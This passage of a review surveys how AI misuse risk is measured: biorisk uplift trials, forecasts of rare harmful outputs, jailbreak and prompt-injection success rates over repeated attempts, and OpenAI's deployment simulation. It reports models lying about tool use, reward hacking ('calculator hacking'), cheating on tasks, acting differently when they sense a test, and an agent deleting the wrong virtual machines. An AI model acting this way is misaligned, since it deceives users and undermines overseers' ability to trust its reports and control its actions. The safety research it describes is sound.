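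Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group did so. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help. Other results suggested that AI may have helped. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

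The trial had too little power because the tasks were harder than expected. Its planners had assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and a panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The result still makes a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect worth detecting, very unlikely for the average novice using those models. It is much weaker evidence about unusually able or determined people, and a risk estimate may depend on a few of them. Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation, so better models cannot explain why they found a much larger uplift. Most of the difference is probably because their participants answered questions on a screen instead of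 working at a bench.

### Why didn't AI help more?

One explanation is **tacit knowledge**, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better. In the task where the researchers checked, people who used AI more did not do better, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to an AI model.

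Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step chose correctly but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect materials. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. That left only 29 with a workable plan, of whom as many as 41% succeeded at the practical part.

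The people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others would not necessarily have reached 41% with better advice. But the reanalysis weakens the view that manual skill was the only barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and answer badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore a poor upper limit on the uplift from current models, although no later trial of similar size has measured the change.

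### Attempts to reach a number

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* proposes a metric for the real-world risk from models that could help novices, because existing benchmarks measure knowledge without putting it in context. The metric is meant to be open-ended and automated so that it can keep up with new models. Automation makes scores easier to produce, but the record of attacks needed to check them is still missing.

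Anterola and colleagues looked for a test on which to base a common safety threshold, as they had done for hacking. They found none that was unsaturated, accepted by other researchers and relevant to the whole process from planning to attack. Anthropic's trials with experts came closest, but outsiders cannot repeat them. In those trials uplift rose from 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just short of a preset limit of 2, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials had small samples and no confidence intervals, so these changes may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have given less help because it detected that it was being tested.

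They therefore describe what a threshold would require without setting one. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Stronger safeguards would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, AI increased the chance of success by more than a preset factor, such as 2. The increase would have to come mainly from help with the physical obstacles, because more help with planning changes little. Nobody has yet published the expert estimates needed for this simulation.

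Forecasters have tried to link trial results directly to the risk of outbreaks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents thought that if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This increase in risk is large but much smaller than the increase in laboratory performance, as one would expect if intention, materials and other obstacles also matter. After respondents saw the trial's actual results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk fell within a much narrower range. This agreement is useful for planning, but the forecasts could still be wrong.

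A different problem is that each trial describes models that are out of date by the time it is published. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to predict the uplift of a new model from its benchmark scores:

*U* ≈ *β*₁*BM*₁ + *β*₂*BM*₂ + … + *βₙBMₙ*

Each *BM* is a score on one benchmark, and its coefficient *β* describes how much uplift changes with that score. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from past trials, then predict uplift for each new model and run another trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passed a limit. SecureBio has a similar idea, which it calls "correlates of uplift" after the immune measurements that scientists use to predict whether a vaccine protects people. In its version, researchers start with the places where AI helped or misled participants and look for benchmark tasks that test the same abilities.

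The equation is simple, but there is very little data to fit it. Vaccaro and colleagues' review lists nine sets of results. Only five include an uplift ratio, and these come from different tasks with different scoring. Saturation is as much a problem here as in SaferAI's method, and a straight-line formula would miss a sudden jump in usefulness. SecureBio's version may be easier to start with, because one well-recorded trial can provide many examples of good and bad advice.

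### Do the tests already justify precautions?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears. An early study that seemed alarming had no control group with ordinary internet access. The two trials that had such a group and clear statistics, by RAND and OpenAI, found no significant uplift. Getting information is also only an early step in causing biological harm, and Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials for the remaining steps. They recommend research on all of these steps, with more attention to specialised biological tools than to general chatbots.

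Their evidence about the models is now old. The OpenAI trial tested GPT-4 with only 25 people per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But their argument about the whole chain has held up well, since the Active Site trial later found the kind of gap between knowledge and practice that they had warned about. That trial also supplied the laboratory, so it didn't test whether people could get access to one, which sceptics consider another obstacle. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that suitable facilities are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, though many people already have access to one.

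*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers. The review's main theme is the gap between what biological tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. This gap is a reason not to infer a probability of attack from a test score, and no published method overcomes it. High scores may still be relevant to decisions.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that sceptics use "tacit knowledge" to mean two very different things: expert judgement, which can take years to acquire, and basic laboratory techniques, which students and amateurs learn in weeks. Some harmful projects may need little more than the basic techniques. The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. Very few novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks, yet 55% of the control group managed one of them, far more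 than the planners had expected from people without a teacher.

Ho and Berg accept most of the criticisms of the tests but still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The tests had not shown that the model could enable an amateur to build a weapon, but they could no longer rule it out. SecureBio adds that waiting for better evidence has its own risks, which critics of the tests seldom consider. This seems the better argument for precautions, because it depends on how severe a mistake would be and doesn't require treating a benchmark score as a probability. However, safeguards sometimes block legitimate research.

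A researcher writing for METR thinks the Active Site result is a reason to lower estimates of the risk from 2025 models, but still wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because good filters take months to develop and early use shows where they obstruct ordinary science. The researcher suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, and using the faster tests for releases in between. This works only if a company can reverse its decision after a worrying trial. It can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

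## How does scale turn a rare failure into a likely one?

Safeguards can hold throughout a test and still fail after release, because a test contains only a tiny fraction of the queries that a popular model receives. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

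Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. The model would give at least one harmful reply a day on average, though some days might have none.

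If *K* attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies this formula to **jailbreaks**, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. According to the paper, the formula may not hold when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty.

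The formula needs a value for *p*, and a test without any failures doesn't provide one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this situation that uses a small test to forecast how a model will behave over many more queries.

### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues measure each query's **elicitation probability**, the chance that a reply to that exact query shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than just recording whether a single reply shows it. Even if the model refuses every time in a test, these probabilities can show which queries came closest to causing a failure.

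For a deployment of *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, they define three measures. The **worst-query risk** is the highest of these probabilities. The **behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts only queries that cause the behaviour fairly reliably. The **aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once:

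aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

Despite their names, all three measures describe only what the model outputs, not the harm that may follow.

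### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The most dangerous queries in a large deployment will usually be missing from a small test, so Jones and colleagues estimate their probabilities by extrapolation. They first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

A higher probability gives a higher score, and the two logarithms stretch the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line.

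The next step comes from **extreme value theory**, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores its logarithm is close to a straight line:

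log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest scores in the test because ordinary queries reveal little about extreme ones. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that estimators in this field generally use only a few relevant observations.

To make a forecast, let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. By definition, *S*(*Q*) is 1/*n*, so:

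log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

Solving this for *Q* gives −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, the form Schwarzer and Niekum use (the rearranged formula in the original paper has a sign error). Converting this score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−*Q*)), gives the forecast for the worst of *n* queries. For example, in a test of 1,000 queries, we can measure how the probabilities rise from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Extending that trend gives a forecast for the top 0.001%, the level to expect from the worst query in 100,000.

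Jones and colleagues use the same line to estimate the other two measures. For the behaviour frequency, they find the *n* at which the forecast probability equals the threshold, and the frequency is 1/*n*. For the aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment by drawing ordinary queries from the test results and extreme ones from the line.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each of 19 substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

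They also made forecasts with a simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Measure | Ten-score method | Simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all test sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

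For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Larger tests also helped. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

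Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful reply, which a computer can calculate without generating text. A model can word the same information in many other ways, so the chance of getting any harmful reply is higher. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each query and looked for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

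Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned actions, such as a model trying to avoid being shut down. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions while varying the system prompt, the instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a particular job. The average error for individual questions was 0.05 on the ordinary probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in a real task.

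All of these models date from 2024, so the error rates may not apply to current ones. The deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, which would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, but they could not check whether the line stays straight that far.

### Finding replies that almost never occur

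Angell and colleagues address the need to rely on a single reply, and began by showing how much one reply can miss. They gave five small models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak, recorded each model's most predictable reply to each query, and then sampled 10,000 replies per query.

| Model | Queries with a harmful reply, one reply each | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
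|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B with one reply per query, but much safer with 10,000.

Sampling so many replies is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use **importance sampling**. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

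weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

The average weight, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates the original model's chance of a harmful reply. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But it requires access to the model's parameters, and it relies on an AI grader to recognise harmful replies, which adds the grader's errors to the estimate.

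How a user words a request can matter more than what they ask for. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each query in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. One rewrite raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply from less than one in a million to 19%. A test that uses only one wording per request may therefore miss most of the danger.

They then used 30% of the rewritten queries to forecast the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because they split the rewrites at random and so nearly every request in the 70% also appeared in the 30% with different wording. Real users will ask about things that no test included.

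### When the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Replaying past conversations can make a test more realistic, and developers have begun to do this, but people find new uses for a model as it improves. The method also assumes that users don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal will soon send queries unlike any in the test.

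Even a test drawn from the right distribution may be too small to include the most dangerous kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A forecast made by fitting a line through the highest test scores then reflects only the ordinary attacks and can be far too low.

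Drawing the test only from the mildest attacks and the deployment from the others raised the average squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. The paper also proves that, if the deployment is large enough, two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. A developer therefore cannot rely on a general similarity between test and real queries.

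The method also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of more than 60.

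Jones and colleagues reported that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to how the method plots the highest test scores, which makes the line too steep on average. Other errors depend on the model and the behaviour. For example, if scores approach a natural upper limit, a straight line continues past it and the forecast is too high. In larger samples from WildChat, forecasts were too high for some scores and too low for others, so a fixed safety margin would not correct them.

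A better forecasting formula may not help either. If a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no formula that uses only the common prompts can predict the rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to fail more predictably. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also caution that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

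### One attempt or a hundred?

Published safety figures often describe a single attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, had reports on 78 models as of December 2026. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse give the "chance of a break within one attempt". That chance was 1.4% in the chemical test and 2.9% in the biological test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures help compare models, but a determined attacker will try more than once.

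Failures also accumulate without an attacker. Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day should expect to see cheating regularly even at the lower rate, if its tasks resemble the ones in the test.

Gray Swan also holds public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. It reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved a break, so success rates differed widely between people, and using 2.8% in the simple formula as every attacker's chance of success would be a mistake.

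An earlier Gray Swan benchmark shows how the success rate of attacks grows with repeated attempts. It tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

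If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, nearly every attack would have succeeded within 100 tries. The actual rate was lower, probably because some targets are easy to break and others almost never break. Putting an average rate into the simple formula can therefore greatly overstate the danger.

The simple formula can also understate the danger. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests and predicted how many of the requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Applying the formula to each request separately gave an average error of 12.04 percentage points. The formula gives a zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 times, although some of these would succeed with more attempts.

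Feng and colleagues instead assume that the requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, which allows for very small chances that 100 attempts may not reveal. Their forecast for *N* attempts starts from the result for a smaller number, *n*:

share broken within *N* = 1 − (1 − share broken within *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

The method estimates *α* from how successes vary between requests. A larger *α* means the attack succeeds faster on the remaining requests. Estimating *α* this way reduced the average error to 1.66 points. The estimate applies only to the attack and the kind of requests tested, so a different attack or mix of requests would need a new estimate.

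Comparing attack methods on a single attempt can also be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on the first try but more often by the fifteenth. Defenders who prepared only for the method that did better on the first try would have prioritized the wrong one against a persistent attacker.

Another approach is to measure what it costs to break a model's safeguards reliably. The research organisation FAR.AI did this for chemical, biological and cyber misuse in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This cost is more informative than a single-attempt rate for estimating the risk from a persistent attacker, because it accounts for repeated attempts. The risk of accidental failures among ordinary users still depends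 on the number of queries and the chance of failure on each.

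## Can failure rates be forecast by replaying real conversations?

A developer can estimate how often a new model will fail in ordinary use by giving it conversations that people have had with an older one. OpenAI does this before releasing models and calls the method **deployment simulation**. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release, a check that SaferAI's dollar estimates of cybercrime have not had.

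### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers randomly sample users' messages from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. The simulation stops after this one reply because further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

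Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones. For each category on the list, they then finalise the written instructions that an AI grader follows to decide whether a reply belongs in it. The forecast for each category is the share of simulated replies that its grader flags.

If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations. They look for important kinds of misbehaviour missing from the list. For each known kind, they check whether the rate rose or fell as forecast and how close the forecast was to the observed rate. Because the same grader produces both rates, the two can agree even if the grader often mislabels replies.

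### The GPT-5 study

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying information first. The sample left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from OpenAI's employees, corporate customers, API and coding agent.

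The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement to depend on the model emotionally. Most of the other nine concern misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work.

They compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine of the content categories, and its scores are not rates in ordinary use. To convert them, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models:

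log(real rate) = *α* × log(test failure rate) + *β*

The other forecast was simply that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the model's real failure rates. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

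### How good were the forecasts?

The main result is that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in rates (92%), compared with seven of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and all were in categories that Challenging Prompts covers.

The advantage is real but smaller than these percentages suggest. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it could not predict any change. A developer also does not know beforehand which rates will change a lot, and over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

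The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

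| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose. Across all 20 categories, 12 forecasts were too low and seven were too high.

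For the formal test, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, the score is:

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better, and a forecast close to zero scores badly if the misbehaviour is fairly common. By this measure, the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The result does not support the hypothesis that simulation is more accurate (p = 0.66). The simulation's better score on lying about tools almost offset its worse score on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

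The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Assuming no change works well when rates change little. Accuracy here is measured by how many times too high or too low each forecast was.

The simulation had a better average score than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmed, because they had to correct a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the real rates. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not score significantly better than either alternative. The study therefore supports the claim that simulation can detect large changes more strongly than the claim that its exact rates are more accurate.

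### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In **calculator hacking**, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model gets credit in training without doing what its developers intended. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these models' ChatGPT conversations.

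When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found the behaviour, so the method could have warned OpenAI in advance. They call this limited evidence, because it concerns a single behaviour that was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they had predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of its real conversations found none, but this confirms the prediction only if the audit detects every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

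Calculator hacking also had the largest forecast error for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear, but it was three times as common as in GPT-5.2 and 21 times as common as forecast. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional errors of this size make it hard to know whether a large predicted change is real.

There are two possible reasons for such an error. People may talk to the new model about different things, or the test environment may not work like the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

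forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ own-conversation rate) × (own-conversation rate ÷ real rate)

The forecast and the own-conversation rate come from the same model in the same test environment, so the first ratio measures the effect of using older conversations. The second ratio compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the environment. If one ratio is too high and the other is too low, the errors partly cancel.

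The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the test replies differently from ChatGPT's own system. They have since corrected this. The result is encouraging because a developer can fix its test software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But it comes from a series of similar models, and conversations may change much more after a major new product.

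For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent ones may give better forecasts.

### Evaluation awareness

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it notices a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

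A replayed conversation should contain few signs of a test, because a real user wrote the messages. To check this, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's **chain of thought**, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for **metagaming**, any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

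| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector recognised traditional tests mostly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

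Labelling a finished transcript when asked is different from noticing a test while working on a task, so the detector's near-perfect score on traditional tests doesn't show that GPT-5.2 always knew it was being tested. The metagaming figures are a closer measure of whether it noticed during the task, though they cover only what the model wrote down. These figures, too, are far lower in replayed conversations than in most traditional tests.

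### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may use them hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and online services that have changed since the original session. Recreating them all is often impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

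Williams and colleagues instead have another language model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible response. It can consult the original session, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of online services. It can also run some commands for real in a copy of the code as it was at the time. The original session is useful partly because it records accidents such as a service outage, and unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

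The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared the real end of each session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This is better evidence for forecasting than the judge's opinion, because an agent can behave differently in a simulation even if it looks realistic. But both results come from sessions for which OpenAI had a complete record of the code, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against the judge. Sessions with worse records may be harder to simulate.

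### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors cannot normally see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test forecasts of rare failures. People had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, only somewhat better than chance. An auditor could use WildChat to find out roughly which failures are common, but not to decide a close comparison between two models.

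Auditors usually cannot read a model's full chain of thought. When the misalignment graders worked without it, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Because the WildChat users talked to older OpenAI models, their conversations may also be less useful for predicting how other companies' models behave.

### Failures that a replay would miss

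OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and still considers adversarial tests necessary for finding rarer failures. Developers could also oversample conversations likely to cause trouble and correct for the oversampling, or extrapolate from near misses as Jones and colleagues do. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling for future versions but have not tested it.

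Neither sampling nor extrapolation helps forecast a failure that the model had no opportunity to make in the old conversations. If a new model can send money and its predecessor could not, few or no old conversations will contain a request to do so. Users may also trust a more capable model with different work. A forecast therefore applies to the kinds of conversation in the sample, and becomes less reliable the more a release changes what the model is allowed to do.

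Replaying conversations also covers determined attackers poorly. They make up a small part of ordinary traffic, so a random sample will contain few of their messages. They change their approach when the model refuses, whereas the simulation ends after one reply. The GPT-5 study excluded the API, through which an attacker could automate many attempts, and anyone with something to hide has a reason not to share their data with OpenAI. A low forecast for "violent wrongdoing" therefore applies to ordinary ChatGPT users and is very weak evidence of how well the model would resist a skilled attacker.

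### Later use in system cards

OpenAI now reports deployment simulations in its system cards, the safety and testing documents it publishes with new models. In the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that the model would misrepresent its work in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. It found no calculator hacking and no new kinds of misalignment.

OpenAI should also have checked its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the same system card, but it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. Until it does, most of the published evidence on how detailed forecasts compare with ChatGPT traffic comes from the GPT-5 study. When GPT-5.5 was rerun on its own conversations, the median error was again a factor of 1.5, so the test environment still caused considerable error.

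The forecast for coding agents was less favourable and apparently more accurate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that many of OpenAI's findings about the model's misbehaviour came from simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions at severity level 3, which covers behaviour a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case inside OpenAI, a user approved deleting three virtual machines, but the model could not find them and wiped three others instead.

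OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the method, but the system card gives no figures for the comparison. Some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have made the forecast easier than one based only on the older model's sessions.

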